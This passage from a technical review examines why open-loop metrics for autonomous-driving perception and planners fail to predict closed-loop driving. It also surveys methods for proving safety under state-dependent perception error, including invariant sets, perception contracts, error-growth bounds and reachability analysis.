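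Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43) between displacement error and driving score across seven planners, but the seven pairs of values printed in the paper give −0.14. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1, since planners with less error should drive better. Without TCP, which has by far the largest error and the worst driving score, the correlation is +0.37, so planners with more error tend to drive better. Seven planners are too few to establish that displacement error is useless, but these results don't support using it.

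The two correlations aren't directly comparable, because only three planners (UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt) are in both samples, and the samples use different rules for slow driving. Under the stricter rules, Hydra-NeXt's driving score falls from 73.86 to 65.89. For the three shared planners, the PDM score gives the correct closed-loop order and displacement error gives the reverse. That favours the PDM score, though with three planners any given order would occur by chance one time in six.

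Among the terms of the PDM score, progress has the highest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, and collision avoidance the lowest, at 0.45. Comfort is almost perfect for every planner, so it can't separate them. The full score has a correlation of 0.90, but its advantage over progress depends on two differences of 0.1 points. UniAD's progress is that much higher than Hydra-MDP's, and WoTE's is that much higher than Hydra-NeXt's. If both differences were reversed, progress alone would also reach 0.90.

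Wang and colleagues think SafeDrive fell from third place to fifth because it is cautious. It has the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and they argue that it is then penalized for driving slowly in closed loop. This is plausible, but the table doesn't support it. SafeDrive's progress is the third highest of the eight planners, ahead of both that passed it in the ranking. A count of its slow-driving penalties would show whether the explanation is right.

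Open-loop scores may predict closed-loop driving better within one family of models than across families. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a power law as a single architecture grew in size and training data. The relation did not hold across architectures. A team refining one design might therefore be able to rely on its open-loop score more than a team comparing designs from different laboratories.

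### Turns that a planner can plan but not drive

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a much simpler skill, turning, on 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which rebuild recorded drives as photorealistic scenes. Four of the released planners it tested have a NAVSIM score. On NAVSIM's own turns, 86–95% of these planners' plans succeeded under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same four completed 9–68% of the turns, depending on the planner and the simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

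In the failed turns, the car most often left the road or hit something at the roadside. In nine of ten, it hit no other vehicle, so traffic explains few of the failures.

On HUGSIM, Gao and colleagues ran each turn from eight slightly different starts, shifted for example by half a metre or rotated by 3°. For most planners, between 23% and 41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. The planners corrected most of the initial difference on the approach. The failed runs diverged from the successful ones inside the junction, where the car's heading drifted.

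Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry made three planners fail a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise completed. This happened only when the rotation was to one side, and the side depended on the planner. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. A second experiment, on failed turns, rotated each plan by the car's current heading error, typically 1–2° or less, before the controller received it. This rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while the same rotation in a random direction rescued 3.

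Gao and colleagues came close to measuring the difference between test and operational error. They checked whether a planner called garage placed the car within a metre-wide corridor around the human path 2 seconds ahead. Inside junctions, its plans left the corridor on 2–3% of images from the human driver's positions and on 12% of images when garage drove by itself, which is four to six times as often. Part of this rise would occur even with a perfect plan, since a car that is already off the line may not be able to return within 2 seconds.

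The experiments don't identify the faulty component, because two different faults would produce the same failures. The network may misjudge its heading by a degree or two in a particular view of the junction, or it may estimate the heading correctly but plan too weak a correction because its training included too few recoveries.

Six planners in the turn study have a PDM score, and their ranking by that score is almost unrelated to their ranking by turns completed. The rank correlations from the published table are about −0.1 on AlpaSim and 0.1 on the other two simulators. Six is again a very small sample, and all but one of the planners score within about five points of each other. However, the PDM score does track overall performance on Bench2Drive, so a planner can score well overall and still fail at one common manoeuvre.

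Gao and colleagues also trained a planner, starting from the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Training on recorded drives raised its share of completed AlpaSim turns from 19% to 51%, and a round of DAgger raised it to 76%. When they left out the samples labelled in the planner's own states, the share fell by between 9 and 15 points on the three simulators. The finished planner had a PDM score of 88.5 and completed more turns on AlpaSim and Odyssey than any released planner. DrivoR, the released planner with the highest PDM score (93.7), completed 13% of the turns on AlpaSim.

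Another remedy worked only on the errors it was designed for. The team pushed the car off its line in turns and trained the planner on the recoveries. The planner then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a control trained equally long, but without pushes it completed no more turns than the control. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' theory that disturbances added to an expert's driving prevent errors from compounding exponentially, but it suggests that the pushes didn't put the car in the states where the planner goes wrong.

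Near-collision tests also give much worse results than open-loop scores suggest. Gao and colleagues cite tests modelled on Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, in which the planners UniAD and VAD collided in 89% and 93% of runs. In another set of tests, with 28 kinds of event, the best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%, and gains in open-loop score did not reliably carry over to closed-loop results. Testers choose the dangerous situations in these tests, so the failure rates reflect both the difficulty of the scenarios and the effect of the planner's own errors. The turns are better evidence about the feedback loop because human drivers managed nearly all of them.

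### Unfamiliar views and mismatched objectives

According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *BridgeSim* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results to two causes. The planner's observations shift, and open-loop scores reward a different objective from the one that matters in driving.

The shift in observations can arise in two ways. A simulator's images may look different from real photographs even at a position the human driver visited, or the planner's errors may take the car to positions from which nobody recorded images. Better rendering would address only the first problem. Gao and colleagues found that rendering faults didn't account for the failed turns, and garage's plans were rarely wrong at the human driver's positions. For simple turns, unrecorded positions therefore seem to matter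 more than rendering.

The mismatched objective is easiest to see in slow driving. In NAVSIM, a plan that makes 80% of the possible progress loses 8 points out of 100, whereas in Bench2Drive a single infraction for driving too slowly reduces the route's score by 30%. A planner tuned to NAVSIM can therefore learn to drive slowly enough to score badly in closed loop, even without any perception error. Slow driving is probably not the whole problem, because a better formula doesn't seem to be enough to fix open-loop tests. Wang and colleagues tried simple combinations of the terms, and none exceeded 0.90 on their eight planners.

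### Scoring a perception module by its consequences

Detectors, the perception modules that find other road users, are usually scored with metrics such as average precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms over all recorded images. Missing a parked car 50 m away in another lane lowers the score as much as missing one directly ahead.

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposes judging a detector by its effect on a planner. The planner runs twice on the same recorded scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and the score measures how much the car's predicted future positions differ between the two runs. An error that leaves the plan unchanged does not affect the score.

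In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues placed 16 detectors in a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator and compared several detection scores with how well the system drove. The nuScenes detection score, which also counts errors in properties such as an object's position and speed, correlated more strongly with driving performance than average precision did. They also warned against relying only on planner-centric metrics. This is more direct evidence about perception than the planner studies provide, because only the detector changed.

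A newer proposal needs no planner. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, compute how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of an error. Let the car approach an object with closing speed $\Delta v$ and distance $R$, and let it react after $t_r$ seconds. For an object moving at constant speed, the braking needed to avoid it is

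$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t_r)}$$

A car closing at 8 m/s on an object 20 m away, with a reaction time of 0.3 s, needs only mild braking, 1.8 m/s², to avoid hitting it. For a missed object, the score is the hardest braking that would have been needed at any moment during the miss, including a term for the object's own acceleration. For a phantom object, it is the average braking multiplied by the phantom's duration, which gives the speed lost for no reason. A third score measures the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

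Kaul and colleagues applied the scores to three detection systems on two sets of recorded drives. Between 65% and 93% of the errors scored below their thresholds for a critical error. The scores also changed how the systems compare. On nuScenes, CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT, 40,172 against 36,239, but a third less unnecessary braking in total. On the other data set the order was reversed.

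Many harmless errors still get critical effort scores. Because the calculation ignores lanes and road edges, about 90% of the missed cars with critical scores on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find cases that deserve a closer look, not to replace closed-loop tests.

Weighting errors by consequence doesn't correct for the difference between the states in the recording and the states a car visits. If $c(x)$ is the weight given to an error in state $x$, the open-loop score is $\sum_x q(x)\,c(x)\,\ell(x)$, but the frequencies $q(x)$ still come from the recording. In the side-marking example, giving every wrong reading in the band ten times the weight of an ordinary error raises the weighted error tenfold both in images from good tracking and in operation. For runs that start evenly across the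 8 m strip, the weighted error in operation is still about 16 times that in the test.

A planner-centric weight is also the same for both signs of the error. The readings $x-2$ and $x+2$ both change the controller's correction by 0.2 m per step, so any weight based on the size of that change is equal for the two, but only $x-2$ holds the aircraft at the marking.

The effort scores show how far a recording can differ from closed-loop driving. In one example from Kaul and colleagues, a phantom persisted for 19 seconds ahead of a car moving at about 8 m/s, and the score was 7.2 m/s of lost speed. A car that braked that much would have almost stopped, so its cameras and laser scanner would have recorded a different scene, in which the phantom might have vanished or stayed permanently. The largest score for a single phantom on nuScenes is 200 m/s, far more speed than a car could lose. A score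 this high is possible because the formula restarts at each recorded frame from a speed that the human driver never reduced.

### What closed-loop tests get wrong

Open-loop tests are quick to run, can use real camera images, and give the same result each time. A closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours per model, and its result varies with the random seed. Engineers can also run open-loop tests on a perception module before a controller exists.

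Closed-loop simulators also give conflicting results. In the turn study, AlpaSim and HUGSIM ranked the seven planners in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of about −0.75. One reason is that five of the planners had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. On average, these planners completed 64% of the turns on their home simulator and 36% on the other two. A closed-loop score may therefore partly measure how familiar a planner is with one simulator's images and scenes.

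The photorealistic simulators rebuild each scene from the cameras of one recorded drive, so a view from the human driver's lane is close to a real photograph, while a view from the edge of the road is partly extrapolated. This matters particularly for perception errors, because the images are least reliable in the states where a planner's errors take it. A failure there may come from the network or from the renderer, and a success is equally uncertain evidence of how the planner would drive on a real road.

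Because of scripted traffic, HUGSIM's overall score mostly measures how planners react to staged threats. The simulator inserts vehicles in 81% of scenarios and steers one of them towards the car in a quarter of all scenarios. The recorded human drives, which can't react to these vehicles, score 0.88 out of 1 without them and 0.15 with them. Two planners that both scored 0.46 completed 51% and 68% of the turns.

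*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in Bench2Drive's scoring software. The most relevant one is in the default controller, which turns a planner's path into steering. The controller compares the steering angle towards a point on the planned path with the angle towards the next point on the true route, and in many cases uses the route's angle instead of the planner's. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames.

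The controller thus makes the benchmark partly open-loop. If a planner drifts, the controller uses the route point to steer it back, so the planner never faces the views that its own error would have produced. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues removed the override and reran two planners on a 10-route subset. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's hardly changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. A program that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the route points scored 48.57.

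This doesn't change the order in Wang and colleagues' table, since UniAD is already last on both scores and SparseDriveV2 doesn't use the default controller. But the check didn't cover most of the other planners in that table, so their closed-loop scores may also partly reflect the controller's steering.

The same study also found that the route points were typically 5 m ahead of the car in the training data but 65 m ahead when UniAD drove. After the researchers matched the distances more closely, UniAD's score rose to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32. Some of the apparent gap between open-loop and closed-loop results may therefore come from a mistake in the test set-up.

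The benchmark's comfort score favoured planners that get stuck. It divides each run into one-second segments and counts those without jerky motion, so a car that stands still passes every segment. Across eight planners, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97. UniAD and VAD had the highest comfort scores and stood still for 46% and 48% of the time. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored comfort by distance driven instead, the correlation fell to 0.06. Any average over time has this weakness when a system can come to rest, because most of the data then comes from the resting state.

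Because of these faults, a low correlation between open-loop and closed-loop tests can come from errors in either one. The faults can be repaired, and they don't make open-loop scores more informative.

### What an open-loop report would have to state

An open-loop test of a perception module can be enough to predict closed-loop behaviour if it covers the right states. Chakraborty and Bansal took only open-loop measurements to map the taxiing aircraft's failures, using one image for each state on a grid. Because each measurement was tied to a state, they could combine the measurements with the steering law and the aircraft's motion.

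A single average can't be used this way, even if it weights errors by consequence. NAVSIM reports its five terms separately, which breaks the score down by kind of fault but doesn't show where on the road the faults happen. A usable report would give the error for each region of the state space, with its sign and slope, separately for conditions such as low sun or rain. It would also give the number of images in each region and how many distinct places they come from, because a thousand images of one junction are little evidence about others.

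The report would then need to compare the regions with the states the controller can reach. The table does this for the side marking, using 10,000 test images from good centreline tracking and closed-loop runs with starting positions spread evenly between 4 m left and 4 m right of the centreline.

| Offset from the centreline | Test images | Error of the reading | Share of runs that end there |
|---|---|---|---|
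| 4 to 1 m left | 228 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 m left to 1 m right | 9,545 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 1 to 1.5 m right | 214 | −2 m | 0% |
| 1.5 to 2.5 m right | 13 | −2 m | 37.5% |
| 2.5 to 4 m right | 0 | unknown | 0% |

The average error over all 10,000 images would be less than 5 cm. The rows show an error of −2 m at every offset from 1 to 2.5 m that has images, so we can work out that the aircraft would come to rest at 2 m. They also show that the test has no images from 2.5 to 4 m, although some runs start there.

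The last column requires closed-loop runs or a calculation. An engineer with only the first three columns can get a cautious substitute by starting from every state where operation may begin and following the loop forwards, using the full range of errors measured in each region. If this leads into a region with no images, the engineer can't tell what happens next but knows where to collect more. A planner for cars has many more state variables than this example, including the positions of other road users, so nobody can fill in every region. For driving, the turn study suggests starting with the car's heading error at the entry to a junction, in steps of about 2°.

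## Proving safety when perception error depends on the state

Most of a safety proof consists of calculating every state the feedback loop can reach from every possible start, given the full range of measured errors in each region. If none of those states is dangerous, the machine will not reach a dangerous state, as long as the error ranges are right. But nobody can measure the error on every image a camera might take, so the ranges apply only in a region with good data. The proof therefore seems circular, because the ranges apply only if the machine stays in that region, and it stays there only if perception is accurate.

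### Why the argument isn't circular

The circle disappears once the argument keeps track of time. The error at one step depends on the state at that step, and the state at the next step depends on the error at this one, so neither depends on itself. To use this, an engineer picks a set $S$ of states and shows three things:

1. The machine starts in $S$.
2. In every state in $S$, and in all the surroundings under consideration, the perception error stays within a stated limit, which may vary from state to state.
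3. From every state in $S$, every error within the limit and every expected disturbance lead to a next state that is also in $S$.

The machine starts in $S$, so its first error is within the limit. Its second state is therefore also in $S$, so its second error is within the limit, and so on for as long as the machine runs. This proof by induction shows that $S$ is an invariant set. It requires no assumption about perception outside $S$, where the network may be wrong in any way.

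The starting condition is essential because the same reasoning is equally consistent for an aircraft beside the painted marking, where wrong readings keep it in the band where those errors occur.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) show in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* that the same logic works in continuous time. They describe the safe set by a function that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The controller must choose actions that keep this function from falling too fast, with an extra margin proportional to the limit on perception error. This limit may differ from one image to the next, and it needs to hold only for images taken inside the safe set. Lin and colleagues point out that a suitable function may not exist if the limit is too large.

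### The side marking with gusts

In the side-marking example, the gain is 0.1, and the network reports $x - 2$ instead of $x$ when the aircraft is between 1 and 3 m to the right of the centreline. With a gust $d$ of at most 0.1 m in either direction at each step, the loop is

$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.9\,x - 0.1\,e(x) + d$$

Suppose an engineer knows only that the error never exceeds 2 m. If the aircraft is at most $h$ metres from the centreline, its next offset is at most $0.9h + 0.2 + 0.1$. This is no larger than $h$ only if $h$ is at least 3 m. The engineer can therefore use the uniform bound to prove that an aircraft starting within 3 m of the centreline stays within 3 m, but not to prove a tighter limit, such as the 1.5 m that Boeing required for TaxiNet.

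Suppose the engineer also knows that the error is zero at every offset below 1 m. From such an offset $x$, the next offset is at most $0.9|x| + 0.1$, which is also below 1 m. So an aircraft that starts within 1 m stays within 1 m forever. The network, the gusts and the largest error are the same as before. The only difference is that the engineer knows where the errors occur.

The 3 m figure partly reflects real behaviour, because an aircraft in the band does creep towards 3 m if it meets full gusts to the right at every step. The uniform bound can't rule this out, because it is the same for an aircraft in the band as for one on the centreline.

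The readings inside the set don't have to be exact. The next offset stays below 1 m if $0.9|x| + 0.1|e| + 0.1 < 1$, which is the same as

$$|e(x)| < 9\,(1 - |x|)$$

On the centreline, the network could be wrong by almost 9 m without the aircraft leaving the set. Half a metre out it could be wrong by 4.5 m, at 0.9 m by 0.9 m, and at 0.99 m by only 9 cm. Accuracy matters most at the edge, where images from good tracking are rarest. (A network with errors of several metres near the centreline would steer badly, of course, but within this limit it would not steer the aircraft out.)

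The proof has no margin at the edge of the set, so small changes break it. If gusts can reach 0.11 m, then 23 consecutive full gusts to the right carry an aircraft from the centreline to the 1 m line, where the marking misleads the network. Random gusts almost never produce such a sequence, but a steady crosswind does. If gusts are at most 0.05 m, the proof still holds with network errors of up to half a metre, even at the edge of the set.

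The proof also fails if the aircraft starts outside the set, in the band. A change in the surroundings can break it too. If the network starts to confuse the lines at 0.9 m in poor light, the actual error there is 2 m, but the allowed error is only 0.9 m. A smaller set wouldn't help, because gusts of 0.1 m can push the aircraft past 0.9 m even when every reading is correct.

### Perception contracts

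For a real network, nobody has a formula for $e(x)$. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) deal with this by splitting the proof into a part about the network and a part about everything else. The link between them is a perception contract, a map $M$ that assigns to each true state $x$ a set of outputs the perception module may give there. It must meet two conditions:

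- **Conformance:** in every state of a chosen region, and in every environment under consideration, the network's output lies in $M(x)$.
- **Correctness:** if the controller receives some output from $M(x)$ at every step, no matter which, the machine always meets its safety requirement.

Engineers can test conformance on the network alone because it doesn't involve the dynamics, and they can prove correctness with tools for ordinary control systems because it doesn't involve the network. A contract that allows larger perception errors makes conformance easier to meet but correctness harder to prove, as three possible contracts for the side-marking example show. Gusts are again at most 0.1 m.

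| Outputs the contract permits | Conformance | What follows from the contract |
|---|---|---|
| anything from $x-2$ to $x+2$, everywhere | holds | a start within 3 m stays within 3 m |
| exactly $x$, everywhere | fails between 1 and 3 m | every start returns to within about 1 m |
| exactly $x$ within 1 m, anything from $x-2$ to $x+2$ beyond | holds | a start within 1 m stays within 1 m |

The contract in the middle row gives the strongest result, which is false for the real aircraft.

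Li and colleagues prove that the real system is safe if a contract meets both conditions and conformance holds in every state the system can reach. They admit that this "may seem circular", since the reachable states depend on the network, but answer that a very rough region containing those states is enough. In the example, the engineer first uses the 2 m bound to show that the aircraft stays within 3 m, then tests conformance over those 3 m. The contract in the last row then gives the 1 m result.

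The proof can even skip the rough region, because it is enough for the network to satisfy the contract in every state the loop can reach when the contract replaces the network. The starting state is one of these, so the network's first output satisfies the contract. The second state is therefore reachable in the same way, and so on by induction. In the example, these reachable states are the offsets below 1 m.

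Li and colleagues compare their work with that of Păsăreanu, Mangal and others, who start instead from the safety requirement. They derive the weakest assumption about perception that would guarantee safety, without examining the network. The limit $9(1-|x|)$ is an assumption of this type.

### Fitting a contract to data

Li and colleagues represent $M(x)$ as a ball whose centre and radius depend on the state. They draw random states and environments, render the images and record the network's outputs. They fit the centre to these outputs by ordinary regression, so that it gives the typical output for each state and the contract accounts for any systematic offset. They then fit the radius by quantile regression to the distances between the outputs and the centre.

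Quantile regression differs from ordinary regression in how it penalizes errors. To get 91% of the samples inside the ball, it applies a penalty of 0.91 for each unit a sample lies outside and 0.09 for each unit it lies inside. About 91% of samples then fall within the fitted radius, which can vary with the state.

The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a share measured on random samples can differ from the true share. For the true share to be at most $\epsilon$ below the measured one, with probability $1-\delta$, one needs

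$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

samples. With $\epsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 0.1\%$, this is about 34,500. Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract that someone fixed before drawing the samples, while Li and colleagues use the same samples for fitting and for scoring. With so many samples and a smooth fit, the difference is probably small, and a fresh set would settle it.

The share of sampled images on which perception meets the contract is a weaker guarantee than full conformance, which requires the contract to hold in every state. For example, a contract that requires perception to return the exact offset in every state has a measured conformance of 97.7% on images from good centreline tracking. A proof that relies on this contract concludes that every start is safe, but many runs end at the marking. A conformance target of 90% would not catch this, because the errors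 are concentrated in one place and the feedback loop drives the system there.

### Finding the light in which an aircraft can land

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated automatic landing. The aircraft flies at 10 m/s down a 3° slope that starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m. A neural network finds known points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a sequence of shrinking boxes and break off the approach if it leaves them.

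The environment has two parameters, the brightness of the ambient light (0.2 to 1.2, normally 1.0) and the sun's angle to the runway (about −6° to 34°). The algorithm fits one contract for the whole range and computes all the states the aircraft could reach under that contract. If they all lie in the boxes, the proof is complete. If at some moment they all lie outside, the algorithm reports a failure. If only some lie outside, it splits the set of starting states in two, removes lighting conditions in which the outputs are far from the true values, and fits a new, tighter contract to the remaining data.

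After 12 rounds, the proof succeeded for starts up to 5 m to either side and 2 m above or below the planned height. The lighting conditions that remained form an irregular region:

- Below a brightness of 0.6 or above 1.15, the algorithm removed many of the conditions.
- At a nearly normal brightness of 0.95 to 1.1, it also removed sun angles between about 14° and 23°, where glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points.
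- At 0.4 to 0.6, the same sun angles remained, because the sun made up for the weak ambient light.

A rule with separate limits for brightness and for sun angle would therefore either miss the glare or ban some safe landings.

The proof of correctness covers every start and every permitted output. Li and colleagues checked only samples of outputs against the contract, and 92.4% of the 40,000 conformed. They also ran 30 complete landings in the approved conditions, all of which met the requirement. In these landings, 98.6% of the outputs conformed. The other 410, about 14 per landing, fell outside the contract, and the proof stops applying to a landing after its first such output. One landing left the computed set of reachable states, though it stayed in the boxes. The landings are therefore evidence that the system tolerates some violations, which the theorem doesn't prove.

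Eight of ten simulated landings outside the approved conditions failed, so the conditions the algorithm removed were mostly unsafe. With a wider range of starting heights, from 100 to 140 m, the algorithm returned a failing combination of starts and lighting instead of a proof, and all 30 simulated landings from that combination failed.

A second study, of a drone that flies through gates in a laboratory, is harder to fit into this scheme because the drone's perception error depends on how it got to a state as well as on the state. The drone estimates its position with a particle filter, which combines the current image with earlier ones. Li and colleagues therefore sampled along the planned path, to get histories like those in flight, and aimed for only 70% conformance. All 20 simulated flights in the approved fog and light met the requirement, compared with 1 of 20 in other conditions.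 The contract's data represent a drone that follows the planned path closely, but not one that has drifted off it and so has a different history.

### Error limits that grow with distance from the data

A contract needs data over a whole region. Dean and colleagues start instead from the states in the training set and limit how fast the error can grow around them. Let $R_0$ be the largest error on the training data, and let $S$ now stand for the most that the error can grow per metre of distance from the nearest training state. The limit holds up to some radius $r$. If the machine is never more than $D$ from the training data, its error is at most

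$$E \le R_0 + S D$$

The distance depends in turn on the error. Let $D_0$ be the greatest distance the machine would reach with perfect perception, because of gusts or because its planned path leaves the data. Let $\Phi$ be the loop's sensitivity, the largest displacement that errors of up to 1 m can cause. Then

$$D \le D_0 + \Phi E$$

Substituting one inequality into the other gives

$$D \le \frac{D_0 + \Phi R_0}{1 - S\Phi}$$

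This holds if $S\Phi$ is less than 1 and the right-hand side is at most $r$. Induction again makes the argument valid, even though accuracy and closeness depend on each other in the two inequalities, because the displacement at one step depends only on errors at earlier steps.

In the taxiing example, suppose all training images come from the centreline, the error there is at most 0.1 m, and it grows by at most 0.2 m per metre out to 0.9 m. Gusts are at most 0.05 m, so with correct readings the aircraft stays within 0.5 m of the centreline. An error that stays at 1 m shifts the aircraft by 1 m, so $\Phi$ is 1. The formula shows that the aircraft stays within $(0.5 + 0.1)/(1 - 0.2) = 0.75$ m of the centreline, where the error is at most 0.25 m. The marking starts at 1 m, so the proof doesn't require any information about it.

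The condition $S\Phi < 1$ also shows where this approach must fail. If the error can grow by 1 m per metre, it may be exactly $-x$, so the reading is zero wherever the aircraft is and the controller never corrects anything. Dean and colleagues prove that the condition can't be relaxed for a class of systems that includes this one, because above the limit some error function with the permitted slope makes the target unstable. A higher gain reduces the effect of the gusts, but no controller that relies on this reading alone can bring $\Phi$ below 1, because it can't distinguish a reading that is always 1 m too high from a true offset of 1 m.

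For machines with more complicated motion, the choice of controller does affect $\Phi$, so Dean and colleagues include the condition in the controller design. They describe each linear controller by how the closed loop responds to disturbances and perception errors, then use an optimiser to find the best achievable response that keeps the machine close enough to the data. This involves a trade-off, because a controller that reacts less to wrong readings also follows its path less closely.

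These controllers kept the system near its training data in the tests where standard controllers drove it away. One of the three perception methods matches features between images, which can fail abruptly and so violate the assumption that error grows gradually. It still worked, and Dean and colleagues suggest this was because the controller never let the car reach states where the matching fails.

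The theorem is exact if $S$ is right, but $S$ is estimated from samples. Dean and colleagues take many images around each training state, use the steepest error growth they observe, and add a margin. The margin depends on the sample spacing and on an assumed limit on how abruptly the error can change between samples. If the network's output switches from $x$ to $x-2$ within 5 cm, the error changes by 40 m per metre. With samples 5 cm apart, a margin that allows for this is too large for any proof to succeed. Assuming gradual change makes the margin small, but then a narrow strip of wrong readings between two samples goes unnoticed.

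### Sampling a region densely

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* shows by example why an average error can't replace such limits. The machine is unstable, so any offset grows unless the controller corrects it. Perception is perfect within a region except at one point, and it reports zero at that point and everywhere outside the region. A suitable sequence of targets takes the machine to the bad point, where the wrong reading sends it to the edge of the region, and it never returns. The average error inside the region is still exactly zero, because a single point has no weight in an average.

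The remedy in that work is to sample the whole region evenly. During training, the machine has a second position sensor that is simple but noisy. A controller uses it to drive the machine to randomly chosen points in and slightly beyond the region of interest, and records an image and a noisy position at each. The method then estimates the position for a new image by averaging the recorded positions of similar images. With enough samples, this gives an error limit that holds with high probability for every image from the region at once, as long as the machine stays there.

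To show that it stays, one needs a further condition. If the region extends to a distance $r$, and the machine would reach at most $r_{\max}$ with perfect readings, the error limit must be no larger than

$$\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\Phi}$$

In the taxiing example, the region extends 0.9 m and gusts account for 0.5 m of that, so perception errors of up to 0.4 m are acceptable. The limit can be the same everywhere because the region already excludes the marking. Alternatively, dense sampling could correct the errors the marking causes, because the samples would include correctly labelled images between 1 and 3 m.

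The guarantee requires a lot of data. For a quantity with $p$ dimensions, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(p+4)}$, where $T$ is the number of samples. Halving the error takes 32 times as many samples for a single offset, 64 times for a position on a map, and about 1,000 times for a full position and orientation in space. The proof also assumes that each image determines the position, and that similar images come from nearby positions. Glare violates the first assumption. The second involves a smoothness constant that, unlike most of the quantities in the bound, is hard to measure from the training data.

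### Reachability with the error as an opponent

The calculations so far use simple intervals or linear systems. Reachability analysis can handle realistic motion. Chakraborty and Bansal used it with one rendered image for each state, so the perception error was a fixed function of the state. Lin and colleagues replace that function with a range of possible errors. Their calculation still works backwards from failure, but it assumes the most harmful error in the range at each state and moment, so a state counts as safe only if the machine avoids failure whichever errors in the range occur.

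The taxiing aircraft's steering law multiplies the two readings by fixed gains and adds the results, so the opponent's best choice of errors always lies at the ends of their ranges. This makes the analysis exact except for the grid of about a million states. Lin and colleagues chose ranges that covered a given share of the errors on a set of simulated runway images. For a 20-second run starting on the centreline, the usual steering law passed with ranges covering up to 99.68% of the errors. It failed at 99.7%, although some other choices of the two gains still passed.

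The result therefore excludes the largest 0.32% of errors, which matter only if they occur close together. If they are scattered over the runway, the aircraft encounters one about every 300 images and recovers. If they all come from one stretch, such as a crossing where the centreline disappears, every image the aircraft takes there may produce one of these errors.

However, the error ranges are the same in every state, so the opponent may use the worst error at every moment, even where the network is reliable. In the side-marking example, the bound is again 2 m, so the opponent could push an aircraft from the centreline past Boeing's 1.5 m limit within seven steps, which would make every starting state unsafe. If the range depended on the state, an aircraft that started within 1 m of the centreline would never cross that limit. The method could handle such ranges, since the opponent chooses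 separately at each state, but the engineer would have to measure them region by region. In Lin and colleagues' rover study, the range depends on the time spent in the dark, not on position.

Worst-case analysis can find unsafe states that random simulation misses. For the rover, Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every state on the grid, and these runs missed many of the unsafe states. Random errors mostly cancel out, whereas persistent errors, like those at the marking, are closer to the ones the opponent would choose.

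A proof over 20 seconds covers only 100 m of taxiing, whereas an invariant set has no time limit. The proof can be extended to give an invariant set if every state reachable at the end of the 20 seconds is also an approved starting state. The same proof then applies to each following 20 seconds, provided that the error ranges hold along the whole runway.

### Learned models of the camera

Another approach replaces the camera with an image generator, as in the 2021 taxiing model. The generator, perception network and controller then form one large network that verification software can analyse. The images that the generator can produce at each state determine the error range there, so it doesn't have to be measured separately.

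Earlier work used generators that turn random numbers into images, so a proof covered a range of random numbers that doesn't correspond to any range of weather or light. Akinwande and colleagues train a generator that also takes physical quantities, such as the lighting, as inputs, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions.

Akinwande and colleagues mainly test their method on emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, a network estimates the distance from a small camera image, and a controller chooses the braking force 20 times a second. They divide the starting states, with distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells. For each cell, their software simulates many random runs and marks the cell as unsafe if any of them crashes. If none crashes, it computes, step by step, ranges that contain every possible image, distance estimate, braking command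 and next state. If these ranges become too wide to exclude a crash, the software splits the cell into smaller parts, analyses several steps together, or works backwards from the crash.

| Camera model | Software | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generator, grey images | earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Older generator, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
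| New generator, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Nearly all of the undecided colour cells are ones the software had not yet analysed. Analysing the grey cells took 1,043 hours on a fast graphics processor, and the colour cells have taken 550 hours so far. Working backwards decided 3,774 of the 6,536 safe grey cells, more than any other step.

Most of the unsafe cells have little to do with perception. The car in the model can brake at no more than 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. By this calculation, in nearly a third of the starting states the car is too close and too fast for any controller to stop it in time, and these states account for roughly nine in ten of the unsafe cells.

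The colour result also required a change to the perception network. The original design uses attention, which is hard to verify, so Akinwande and colleagues substituted a simpler network. In ten hours the software proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with one of the original size. But the simpler network's distance estimates were off by 0.38 m on average, compared with 0.17 m for the larger one. For now, a manufacturer that wants a proof may have to accept a less accurate network.

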